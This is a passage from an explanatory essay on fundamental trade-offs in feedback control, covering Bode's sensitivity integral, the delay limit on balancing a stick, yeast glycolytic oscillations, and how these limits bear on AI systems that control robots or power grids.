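Some trade-offs remain whatever the designer wants. The clearest are in feedback control, where a system measures an error and acts to reduce it, as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. Feedback handles slow and fast disturbances differently. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. The controller reduces the disturbance to a tenth of its size if S is 0.1 and doubles it if S is 2.

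In the 1940s the engineer Hendrik Bode proved that, for a wide class of feedback systems,

∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up. Wherever S is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so S must be above 1 somewhere else to balance it. Engineers compare this to a waterbed, which rises in one place when someone pushes it down in another.

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band of frequencies one unit wide, which contributes −2.3 to the integral. If the controller can act over only two further units, it has to amplify disturbances there by an average factor of about 3.2, because 2 × ln(3.2) ≈ 2.3. If it cuts disturbances in the first band to a hundredth, that factor rises to 10. As in the forest, better performance against the expected disturbances makes the system worse against the others, but here the trade-off follows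 from a theorem about every controller in the class.

The limits are stricter for a system that falls over when nobody controls it. Take a weight on top of a light stick that a person balances on one hand. If the person reacts after a delay of τ seconds, errors in what they see affect the stick's movement, and at some frequency the amplification is at least

exp(τ × √(g / length))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the factor is at least 1.9 for a stick 1 meter long and 7.2 for one of 10 centimeters. This is why a broom is easier to balance than a pencil. A robot that reacts in 0.01 seconds can get the factor for the short stick down to about 1.1, but only because its delay is shorter. No amount of training or evolution can beat the limit at a given delay.

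Similar limits apply inside cells. In *Glycolytic oscillations and limits on robust efficiency* (2011), Fiona Chandra, Gentian Buzi and Doyle studied the chemical pathway through which yeast gets energy from sugar. The pathway must use some energy before it produces any, which makes it hard to stabilize, and its output sometimes oscillates. Chandra and colleagues showed that these oscillations can be an unavoidable side effect of a pathway that is both efficient and well controlled, although biologists had looked for a purpose in them.

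These limits carry over to AI more easily than results that depend on selection. Survival of the flattest requires frequent mutation, and bet-hedging requires multiplicative growth, so anyone who applies them to a trained network has to find a counterpart to these conditions in training. Bode's proof makes assumptions only about the controlled system and the feedback around it, so an engineer can check whether they hold for a robot without knowing whether the robot's controller came from a textbook, a genetic algorithm or gradient descent.

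The assumptions restrict where the limits apply. Bode's equation covers linear systems, whose response is proportional to the disturbance, and nonlinear systems need different versions of it. A controller that gets advance warning can also do better than one that must wait for an error, just as a driver can steer better after seeing a bend ahead. The limits apply to AI that controls a robot or a power grid, but they have little to do with a language model answering a single question.

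These limits also don't depend on a system's goals. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, either a coherent maximizer or a collection of heuristics that balanced the 10-centimeter stick would amplify its errors at least sevenfold at some frequency.
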